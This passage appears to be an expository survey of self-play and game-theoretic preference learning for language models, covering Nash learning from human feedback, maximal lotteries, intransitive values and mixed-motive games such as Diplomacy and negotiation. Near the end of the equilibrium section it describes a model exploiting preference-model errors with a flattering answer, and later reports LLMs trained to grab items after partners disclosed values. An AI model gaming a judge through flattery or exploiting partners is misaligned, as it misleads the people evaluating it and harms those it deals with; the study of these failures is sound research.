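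A reward model can't fit all of these judgements. Suppose raters compare each case with the next, and the last with the first, and give the expected answer 90% of the time. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, as they were for the three principles. The reward model would give the year of agony and the headache the same score. Adding other comparisons would break the tie, but the new scores would depend partly on which pairs the developer chose.

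If Temkin and Rachels are right, a preference model could still record the judgements accurately, but a series of improvements in self-play would not guarantee an overall improvement. Starting from the long headache, a system could repeatedly accept slightly stronger but much shorter pain until it reached the year of agony, which would be worse than the headache even though every step was a real improvement. Comparing each new version with all the earlier ones would help, but there might be no best version.

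John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. "Better" is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is of "tall". If one person is taller than a second, who is taller than a third, we know without measuring that the first is taller than the third. On this view, one of the judgements in the spectrum must be mistaken. The final one is an obvious candidate, because nobody can imagine a headache that lasts for billions of years.

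Temkin argues that what matters may depend on which cases we compare. Duration matters most when we compare two similar pains, but the kind of pain matters most when we compare agony with a headache. Height is judged the same way in every comparison, so the transitivity of "taller" may be a poor guide to whether "better" is transitive.

If Broome is right, using a single score is justified, and a score that overrides someone's judgement might be correcting a mistake. But the developer could not work out from Broome's view which judgement to override. A reward model might make the rankings along the spectrum consistent by placing the headache as worse than the agony, and that consistency would be no evidence that the ranking was correct.

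*Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a blog post, argues that we should keep assuming transitivity even if moral truth is sometimes circular. Our intuitions are mostly transitive with some errors, so error is the best explanation of any particular cycle. This argument is a good reason to ignore occasional cycles in a large set of ratings. It is less convincing for the spectrum, where people consistently make the same judgements, although they can be consistently wrong.

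### Options that are on a par

Ruth Chang's work suggests another way a single score could fail. Suppose someone is choosing between careers as a teacher and as a nurse, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, adding $100 to the teacher's salary would make teaching better. But it may still not seem better than nursing. Chang concludes that the careers are comparable, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Other philosophers think such options are incomparable.

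Neither view implies a cycle. Teaching with the extra $100 is better than teaching without it, and both are on a par with nursing. "Better than" is still transitive here, but it does not rank every pair.

A single score can't represent this. If teaching and nursing have the same score, the better-paid teaching job must score higher than nursing. Developers could instead keep several scores and count one option as better only if it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. They would also have to let raters say that neither option is better. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that when people must choose between options they rank about equally, their near-random choices can create artificial cycles. Allowing that answer may make a model judge less consistent, though, since GPT-4-Turbo's judgments became more circular when Xu and colleagues let it declare ties.

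The rule for accepting changes would matter too. A system that accepts anything "not worse" than its current answer could go from the better-paid teaching job to nursing, and from nursing to the original teaching job. Neither step is to a worse job, but the last job pays $100 less than the first. A system that accepts only definite improvements would avoid this, but it might never leave teaching, and its answer would then depend on where it started.

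## Turning human preferences into a two-player zero-sum game

Self-play does not need a score for each option. The rules of Go determine which player won without scoring individual moves. A way to pick a winner between two answers would be enough to make a game, and people can do this by choosing the answer they prefer. This is probably the best reply to the claim that values lack the structure that made self-play work. The resulting game has two players with exactly opposed interests, and it always has an equilibrium, even when preferences are circular.

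### Preferences as payoffs

Munos and colleagues built Nash learning from human feedback on this idea. Their preference model estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′. Two policies, π and π′, each answer a question. The payoff of π is its average chance of winning:

P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′) when π writes y and π′ writes y′

The other policy receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs always add up to 1, so either policy can gain only what the other loses, and subtracting a half from both makes the game zero-sum. The aim is to find the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

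π\* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

The minimax theorem applies because a language model can write only finitely many answers up to a given length. Neither side has an advantage, so the value of the game is one half. The equilibrium policy π\* therefore wins at least half the time on average against any rival, including one designed to beat it.

### An equilibrium among three answers

Suppose people compare three answers to a dilemma. 70% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 80% prefer c to a.

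| Chance that row beats column | a | b | c | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 50% | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| **b** | 30% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| **c** | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would give c the highest score, and a language model that fully maximized this score would always answer c. But a rival that always answered b would beat it 60% of the time. Always answering b or always answering a would be even easier to beat, since b loses to a 70% of the time and a loses to c 80% of the time.

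The equilibrium is a mixture against which every answer wins exactly half the time. Call the probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c.

1. Answer a beats b by 20 points more than an even split and loses to c by 30. It breaks even if 0.2·p_b = 0.3·p_c.
2. Answer b beats c by 10 points and loses to a by 20. It breaks even if 0.1·p_c = 0.2·p_a.
3. So p_c is twice p_a, and p_b is three times p_a. The probabilities must add up to 1, which makes them 1/6 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/3 for c.

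Answer b gets the largest share of the mixture even though its average win rate is no better than a's. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. People prefer c to a by a wide margin, so the mixture needs plenty of b, which they prefer to c, to stop a rival from exploiting it by playing c.

Oddly, if 90% of people preferred a to b instead of 70%, a's probability would fall from 1/6 to 1/8.

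### The penalty and the Nash-MD update

Munos and colleagues keep the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, here called the reference policy μ. The preference model may be more accurate on answers like those μ writes, and μ may be known to be safe. The payoff becomes

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ)

KL(π, μ) is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over the answers π writes, and τ sets the size of the penalty. If μ gives an answer 1% of the time and π always gives it, KL is log 100, or about 4.6. With τ at 0.01, the penalty equals about 4.6 percentage points of win rate.

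Each player's penalty is a gain for the other, so their interests are still exactly opposed. Munos and colleagues prove that the new game has only one equilibrium. But the penalty weakens the guarantee, because a rival that is further from μ than the equilibrium policy can win more than half the time, as long as its extra wins don't outweigh its extra penalty.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps.

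1. Blend the current policy π_t with the reference to make an opponent: π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ). Here η is the step size, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.
2. Work out how often each answer y would beat this opponent.
3. Raise the probability of the answers that win most: π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t^μ)).

Suppose the current policy and the reference both give answers a, b and c with probability 1/3 each, and η is 1. Answer c wins 56.7% of the time against this mixture, and a and b each win 46.7%. One step raises c's probability to 35.6% and lowers the other two to 32.2% each. Without a penalty, c's probability would keep rising relative to b's until a's fell below 1/6, after which b would have a higher win rate than c.

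Many learning methods would circle the equilibrium forever in such a game. The pull towards μ prevents this, and Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's latest policy converges, not just the average of its policies over time, so developers don't have to store old versions of a large model. With a suitably shrinking step size, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and this policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). When τ is 0.1, this bound falls below 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes that each step can set every answer's probability exactly, which a neural network can only approximate.

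In the summarization experiment, PaLM 2, another language model, judged the results. A version of Nash-MD that trained against the current model blended with a little of the reference model beat pure self-play 59% of the time and a model trained with a reward model 60% of the time. The version trained only against the reference did worst of all the trained models. Even in comparisons with the reference itself, it won 94% of the time, while self-play won 98%. The researchers did not tune each method separately, and they caution that the experiment doesn't establish which approach is better.

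### Why one model can play both sides

If people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, they should prefer B to A 30% of the time. This property, called antisymmetry, lets a single policy play against itself.

If a learner then plays against an identical copy of itself, an answer does equally well against the same opposing answer whichever copy gives it. The two copies would always make the same updates, which is why Swamy and colleagues could prove that one no-regret learner is enough.

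In practice, their algorithm, SPO, has one model produce several answers, compares them with each other, and rewards each according to the share of comparisons it wins. An answer's reward changes as the model changes. In the example above, c scores 57% against an even mixture of the three answers. Once the model always gives c, c scores only 50%, while b would score 60%.

Swamy and colleagues tested this with deliberately circular preferences. In one test, three groups with different but consistent rankings chose among three options. SPO came very close to the equilibrium for a range of group sizes. A policy trained with a reward model ended up choosing one option almost exclusively, even though the reward model was updated throughout training.

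The other test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge preferred the robot to finish far from the centre, but any finishing point lost to points in the next eighth of a turn around the circle, so no direction was best. During training, the robot's finishing point moved round in full circles. Averaged over training, the finishing points covered the directions as an equilibrium policy should, but training never settled on a single policy that did so.

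When the researchers reversed some of the judge's verdicts at random, SPO matched the reward model on some robot-control tasks and did noticeably worse on others. SPO did not average out mistakes across many comparisons, as a reward model can. None of the tests used a language model.

Antisymmetry can also fail in practice. A judge that favours whichever answer it sees first may give each of two answers a 60% chance of winning when that answer comes first. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that several preference models in use, including the one Munos and colleagues used, do not guarantee that the two probabilities add up to 1. Developers can fix this by running the judge on both orders and averaging the results, which takes twice as many comparisons.

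### What happens to majorities and minorities

Voting theorists have studied the same equilibrium since the 1960s under the name "maximal lottery". Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the target of Nash learning is a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two options choose at random. They argue that a maximal lottery combines people's preferences better than a reward model does.

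One of their examples has five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue, but red wins seven of its ten comparisons with the other colours and blue wins only six, because the people who like red put blue below green. The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 such simulated comparisons. When trained with a reward model, it learned to answer red almost every time, but it learned to answer blue when the researchers removed green from the options. When trained with SPO, it learned to answer blue in both cases.

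When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, SPO produced each colour about a third of the time, while training with a reward model always produced green, an arbitrary choice.

Maximal lotteries have strong theoretical support. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can combine people's rankings into a single ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only way to meet the corresponding conditions if the rule may choose at random. Under maximal lotteries, adding a near-copy of one option also leaves the chances of the others unchanged, which is useful for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways.

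When one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium always gives that answer. Shi and colleagues prove that this holds even when the preference model makes large errors. A model that estimates a 55% majority at 90% still leads to the right winner, as long as it puts every majority on the correct side of 50%. If there is no such winner, but the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A add up to 1 for every pair of answers, the equilibrium uses only answers from the smallest group whose members all beat every answer outside it.

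Liu and colleagues showed that reward models cannot represent majority cycles. They also prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only in a limited sense. If 51% of people prefer the first of two answers, the equilibrium gives that answer every time, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise preferences into payoffs can guarantee a single equilibrium that matches a chosen target, such as giving each answer in proportion to its support.

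Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is at least less sensitive than a reward model to small changes in the population. Their example has three answers and three types of people. Each type has a firm preference on one pair of answers and none on the other two pairs, and the firm preferences form a cycle. If the first type makes up 30% of people and the other two make up 35% each, the equilibrium gives the three answers with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A model that maximizes a reward always gives the first answer, and it would switch entirely to the second if the first type became slightly more common than the others.

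But the equilibrium can also jump. In the cycle of a, b and c, suppose the share of people who prefer b to c falls from 60% to just above 50%. The equilibrium probabilities approach 0% for a, 60% for b and 40% for c. If a few more people change their minds and c narrowly beats b, c beats everything and its probability jumps to 100%. An error of one percentage point in the preference model could therefore put c at about 40% when the correct probability is 100%, or the reverse.

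### Whether a lottery can answer a moral question

Suppose a dying patient asks how long they have left. Answer a gives the doctors' estimate, b offers comfort without a number, and c asks how much the patient wants to know. If people's preferences are those in the example, a model at equilibrium would give the estimate to one patient in six, offer comfort to half, and ask a third how much they want to know.

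The lottery is arguably fair to the people who supplied the preferences. If the developer chose any single answer, a majority would prefer a different one, but no majority has that complaint about the lottery. Swamy and colleagues similarly say that the lottery never leaves a large part of the population consistently unhappy.

It is harder to defend to the patients. Two people in the same situation would get different treatment, and the model could give neither of them a reason for the difference. A user who didn't like an answer could also keep asking until a different one came up. If answer a had a probability of 1/6, getting it would take six attempts on average.

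A lottery gives each patient one of the three original answers in full, so it is not a compromise in the usual sense. A compromise would be a new answer, perhaps one that offers comfort and then asks whether the patient wants an estimate. If a majority preferred this answer to each of the other three, the equilibrium would always choose it. A lottery may therefore mean that the model has not yet produced a good enough answer, and a developer could treat it as a reason to look for one.

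Random variation seems harmless for questions of taste, such as a favourite colour. It is more troubling if one of the answers is right, because the lottery then gives a wrong answer at least half the time, whichever of a, b and c is right. For someone with no idea which is right, the lottery makes the results less variable by avoiding the risk of a fixed choice that is wrong every time, but its answers are no more likely to be right on average.

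The objection that a lottery over answers is not a view is therefore partly correct. The probabilities are set so that no rival beats the lottery, and they needn't match anyone's confidence in the answers. A model that was unsure what to tell the patient would have more reason to say so than to pick an answer at random and sound certain.

### Results with language models

Direct Nash Optimization, which Corby Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one of several attempts to make this kind of training practical. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method from its published description and applied it to two small models. Each round works as follows.

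1. The model being trained, called the student, writes five answers to each prompt. A stronger teacher model, GPT-4o in the main runs, supplies a sixth.
2. GPT-4o scores all six from 0 to 6.
3. The system pairs answers that scored at least 5 with answers that scored at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough if the student's answer beat the teacher's.
4. Training makes the student more likely to write the better answer in each pair and less likely to write the worse one. It also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds.

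After three rounds, both models won more often against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge and an adjustment for answer length.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% | 2,237 characters | 3,786 characters |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 characters | 7,506 characters |

GPT-4o was the teacher, the scorer, the opponent and the final judge, so the students may partly have learned to sound like GPT-4o. When Tsai and colleagues used a larger open model from each student's family as the scorer, the students kept 62% and 82% of the gain, but GPT-4o was still the final judge. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

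In a separate set of runs with the Llama model, removing the teacher's answers lowered the adjusted win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, erasing more than half of the improvement over the untrained model. The unadjusted win rate barely changed, so the size of this effect depends on the adjustment for length. Removing the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the adjusted win rate from 44.9% to 35.0% in the closest available comparison. Keeping these pairs may serve some of the same purpose as keeping old opponents in population training.

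These results are encouraging for the training recipe but provide little evidence about equilibria. Tsai and colleagues did not test circular preferences or evaluate the mixture of all versions, which is the policy the convergence theorem is about. In theory, an answer's score should be its win rate against the current model, so the score changes as the model does. But GPT-4o scored answers against a fixed list of criteria, and such scores can't form a cycle within a batch.

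Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, replace the single opponent with a group, which can be earlier versions of the same model. Each update raises the probability of answers that do well on average against the whole group. They report that this does better than two-player methods on instruction-following tests. If all the players face the same preference model, the average policy approaches equilibrium. They also gave players different preference models, to represent people with different standards. They report good results but have no guarantee for this version, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss.

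A developer can also compute an equilibrium without further training. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) had a model write 64 answers to a prompt and used a preference model to compare all 2,016 pairs. They then solved the resulting game exactly and drew the final answer from the equilibrium. The table shows how often these answers beat reference answers from each dataset, counting ties as half. A separate language model judged the answers to 100 prompts per dataset.

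| Dataset | Ordinary answers | Answers drawn from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

On summaries, this method did about as well as a preference-trained version of the model. But it can only choose among answers the model already writes, so it can't produce one that the model would almost never write.

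### What the equilibrium guarantees

In the game without a penalty, no rival policy beats an exact equilibrium policy more than half the time on average, according to the preference model used. This holds even when preferences are circular. This guarantee does not cover how people would judge the same answers if the model is wrong about people's preferences.

Suppose a model finds a fourth answer to the dilemma, d, which flatters the reader. Most people would see through it, but the preference model was trained on few answers like it and gives it a 55% chance of beating each of a, b and c. Because d now beats every other answer, the equilibrium always gives d, and errors in just three comparisons have removed all the answers people had considered. Training against a model judge tends to find such errors, as Zhou's experiments with arithmetic showed, and here both players would be searching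 for them.

Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to depend less than a reward model on which answers people compared. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a preference model gives the same probability that people prefer y to y′ however the developer chose the pairs, whereas a reward model's scores can change with that choice. But they acknowledge that with limited data, a preference model is also less accurate where it was trained on fewer comparisons.

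Hosseini and colleagues work out how much such errors can matter. Let ε be the preference model's typical error on pairs of answers from the original model, and let C be 1 divided by the probability of that model's rarest possible answer. Given enough samples, their method guarantees that

best rival's true win rate ≤ 1/2 + (3/2)·ε·C

With ten equally likely answers and a typical error of two percentage points, a rival could at worst win up to 80% of the time. The researchers also prove that for any method, there is a case with these same numbers in which some rival wins at least 53.5% of the time. If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the upper bound guarantees nothing unless the typical error is below about 0.03 percentage points.

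The rare answers a model would need to improve on its raters' values are also hard to find. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a standard method learns only from answers its current policy writes, so it almost never tries the ones it needs. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the method has at least a 90% chance of remaining far from equilibrium for the first 1.8 billion or so samples. The paper proposes training an additional policy to look for answers where the learner has explored too little. In theory, this removes the exponential sample requirement, and a practical version outperformed the methods it was compared with in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

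Better exploration would help a model find answers that the preference model favours, but it would not make the preference model accurate on those answers. Collecting new human comparisons along the way would help only if people could judge the answers well.

Even a perfect preference model would guarantee only that people prefer the answers. If 90% of people prefer a mistaken answer to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, and a rival that gave the correct one would lose 90% of comparisons.

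## Why the equilibrium guarantee ends when interests are partly shared

When two answers compete for a judge's preference, one can win only if the other loses. Many moral questions are instead about how people who need each other should divide work, keep promises or share what they have, and a bad arrangement can leave everyone worse off. A model could practise on such questions by playing with copies of itself in games where the players' interests partly overlap. Self-play can still reach an equilibrium in these games, but an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff against other players, and there may be many equilibria.

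### Dividing ten coins

Suppose two players have to divide 10 coins. Each claims an amount without knowing the other's claim. If the claims add up to 10 or less, both players get what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) uses a version in which players can claim only 3, 5 or 7. The table gives the row player's coins first.

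| | Claim 3 | Claim 5 | Claim 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Claim 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Claim 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. Even a player who gets only 3 coins can't gain by changing alone, because a larger claim would leave both with nothing.

Now suppose that one training run settles on 5 and 5, while another teaches player 1 to claim 7 and player 2 to claim 3. Both runs are stable. But if player 1 from the second run meets player 2 from the first, they claim 12 coins between them and both get nothing. Such a loss can't occur in a two-player zero-sum game, where combining players from different equilibria leaves neither worse off. The stability of the two runs is also no evidence about which division is fair.

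A single network that plays both sides can't learn the 7–3 division unless it can tell the two roles apart. It might learn to claim 5, or to claim 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7. The second policy is also stable, because against a copy of itself a claim of 3 or 7 earns 3 coins on average, while a claim of 5 would earn only 2.1. But the copies both claim 7 in about a third of their games, and they average 3 coins each when they could have had 5.

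There is some reason to expect the equal split. O'Connor reports that it is more likely to evolve than an unequal split in models where strategies that earn more become more common. For example, if all three claims start out equally common, a claim of 5 earns 3.3 coins on average, a claim of 3 earns 3, and a claim of 7 earns 2.3.

Self-play can appear to discover fairness here because the game leaves out differences between the players, such as one being hungrier or having done more of the work. Suppose player 2 benefits twice as much from each coin as player 1. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' benefits, still gives them 5 coins each. The egalitarian solution makes their benefits equal, so player 1 gets 6.67 coins and player 2 gets 3.33. Maximizing the total benefit would give player 2 all 10.

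The division that players reach in the long run can depend on technical details of how they learn. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) finds that one rule for how players experiment leads to the Nash bargaining solution, while a variant leads to a different division. A developer's choice of bargaining procedure can also determine the outcome. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) describes a procedure that restricts the later demands of whichever player asked for more, which makes the egalitarian solution the only equilibrium.

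### Offers that people refuse

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to divide some coins, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. We can work backwards from the last move, as in Go. A responder who cares only about coins will accept any offer above zero, so the proposer should offer a single coin. Self-play that rewards players only for coins pushes them in this direction, because the responder loses the offered coins by rejecting and the proposer keeps fewer coins by offering more.

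O'Connor notes that people instead make fairly high offers and reject low ones, though the details vary between cultures. A program that had learned to offer one coin would therefore often end up with nothing.

Even a selfish proposer should offer more to people who may reject low offers. *Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness* (2020) considers responders whose minimum acceptable shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the proposer offers a share θ, the chance of acceptance is also θ, so the proposer's average share is θ(1 − θ). Offering 10% earns the proposer 9% on average, while offering half earns 25%, the maximum. The proposer offers more only because it expects a different responder, and its values are unchanged.

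A high offer can also be part of an equilibrium. If the responder rejects anything below 4 coins and the proposer offers 4, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a single game the threat is hard to believe, since rejecting an offer of 3 would cost the responder 3 coins. A reputation for rejecting low offers can make the threat worth carrying out. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes an earlier model in which fairness can evolve if proposers know which deals a responder has accepted in the past.

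### Partners who want the same thing

Players can fail to coordinate even when they share a single score. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it, which adds 20 points to their shared score. One program learned by self-play, another in a population of programs, and a third by practising with a model of human play. The researchers built this model from half of the games they had recorded between people, about 16 in each kitchen.

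Sixty people then each played in five kitchens with one of the programs. The program that had practised with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two programs in the rest. Its overall advantage over each of the other two was statistically significant. In one kitchen, the self-play program used only one of the two pots and waited while its human partner filled the other. In another, it expected people to walk round in a particular direction and kept bumping into them until they gave way.

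In Go, an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help a self-play program that has prepared for the worst. But when players share a score, a partner's unexpected move can hurt them both.

The human model also behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so some of the benefit may have come from variety. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main reason, but variety does seem to help. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested a program trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, and the program coordinated with 73 people better than earlier methods did.

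But even varied self-play partners may not reflect what people care about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. Self-play partners all learn to make onion soup, however varied their methods. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, a program that trained with those partners spoils the plan. The score doesn't include the person's preference, so more self-play with the same score would not reveal it.

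### Conventions that only a copy understands

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine, but two players from separate runs will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Self-play favors the other nine, because a pair that trains together can score 1 with any of them.

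Other-Play shuffles the labels of interchangeable things separately for each player during training, so that the players cannot rely on arbitrary labels. It was tested in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, by shuffling the card colours. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they share information through limited hints. Some programs were also trained to predict whether their own cards were safe to play or discard.

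| Training | Score with the partner it trained with | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good if we test each program only with its training partner. The self-play programs had developed private codes that a new partner could misread. One program used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner interpreted the hint as "play your second card".

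Twenty members of a board game club then played with the best Other-Play program and a strong self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program.

A similar method could help in the division game. If developers kept swapping the two players' roles without telling them, the players couldn't learn a 7–3 division, and claiming 5 each would be the best policy left. But developers would first have to decide which players are interchangeable. That kind of decision is easy for card colours, but it is a moral question when the players stand for a parent and a child, or a farmer and a cow.

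### Diplomacy with and without human games

The board game Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players fight for control of Europe, and they can hardly win without temporary allies. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used the version in which players cannot talk. Its program, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player variant, which is zero-sum, DORA averaged 78% of the points against top human players, after adjusting for luck.

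The results were different in the seven-player game. The researchers put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another, so the single copy would average 14.3% of the points if the programs were equally good. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| Single copy | Six copies | Single copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
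| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

In Diplomacy, an order to support an ally's attack works only if it exactly matches the ally's order. Either of two plans might work well if everyone follows it, but a player who follows one while everyone else follows the other gets no support. Two runs of the same method each did badly when outnumbered by the other, which suggests they had reached different equilibria.

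Much of the same team later trained a program called Diplodocus with a penalty, like AlphaStar's, for moving away from human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. Among the 43 players with at least five games, the Diplodocus versions ranked first and third and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

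Even when programs started from human play, training without the penalty gradually moved them away from it.

Human data helped because it showed the program which conventions its partners would follow. It would have helped in the same way if those conventions had been unfair. Among people who always divide coins 7–3, a program has to learn that division to do well, but its success would not justify the division.

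### Language models in games with mixed motives

Language models learn many human conventions from text before they play any games, which may make self-play safer for them. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had GPT-3.5 negotiate with a copy of itself over books, hats and balls. The players privately valued the items differently, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The reward was

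own score + λ × partner's score

When λ is 1, the game is fully cooperative. When it is 0, each player is rewarded only for its own score, and when it is −1, the game is zero-sum. After each round of 500 games, the researchers trained the model on the dialogues with above-average scores.

| Reward | With a copy, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
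| Both scores added | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The model did not improve against GPT-4 in the zero-sum version, the only one of the three that the minimax theorem covers. Its gains in the other versions are good evidence that self-play can be useful without an equilibrium guarantee. But much of the gain came from learning to follow the rules and reach a deal. When the model was rewarded only for its own score, the share of games against a copy of itself that ended in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. It did not appear to learn sophisticated negotiating tactics.

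Self-play had a worse effect in games that reward greed. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained models from several families on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. Each player was rewarded only for its own points. All the models ended up greedy, including those that started out fairly cooperative. In one game, the players honestly told each other how much they valued some coins, and then each tried to take them all.

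The experiments also tested rewarding players for the total points, and a method called Advantage Alignment. Advantage Alignment encourages moves that help a player's partner when the player has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when the player has done worse. The table shows average points per round in the coin game.

| Player | With its own kind | Against a greedy player | Greedy player's points |
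|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for the total | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Players who cared about the total reward did very well with each other, but greedy players exploited them. Advantage Alignment gave up some of the benefit of cooperation to protect against exploitation, although two of its eight runs still ended in greed. Training against earlier versions alone did not prevent greed. Population training helps players escape cycles, but mutual greed is an equilibrium, so no player gains by being the only one to change.

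### Cooperation from repeated play

Some people would reply that selfish players can learn to cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, there is a probability δ that they will play another. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

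2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the expected total from continued cooperation, and the right side is the expected total from getting 3 points now and 1 in every later round. The condition holds whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%.

O'Connor also discusses gentler strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Such models may help explain why people feel guilt and moral anger. Guilt can lead people to make apologies that require a sacrifice. These apologies restore cooperation after a mistake, but the sacrifice isn't worthwhile for someone who plans to defect again. On this view, self-play among agents who meet repeatedly could produce something like morality without anyone writing it into the reward.

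*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. It tested six language models on four social dilemmas, games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. The models consistently defected when they played once. They cooperated more when the researchers added repetition, reputations, a mediator who could act for the players, or contracts with payments between them. Cooperation increased further in a simulated population where the most successful models became more common. Contracts and mediation worked best, while repetition worked much less well when partners changed.

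They also prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of these four arrangements can have an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. Cooperation is therefore possible, but it can take many different forms.

For example, suppose two players both cooperate for two rounds, then player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the third, and this pattern repeats. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever. Player 1 averages 2.33 points per round and player 2 averages 1.33. With a 90% chance of another round, neither can gain by breaking the pattern. Player 2 accepts being exploited because permanent defection would give only 1 point per round.

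### Whether a stable norm is a good one

Stability does count in a norm's favour, because a norm that survives selfish behaviour can do more good in practice than a kinder one that doesn't. In Piche and colleagues' experiment, the players who cared about the total had an admirable aim, but their policy collapsed when they met a greedy player.

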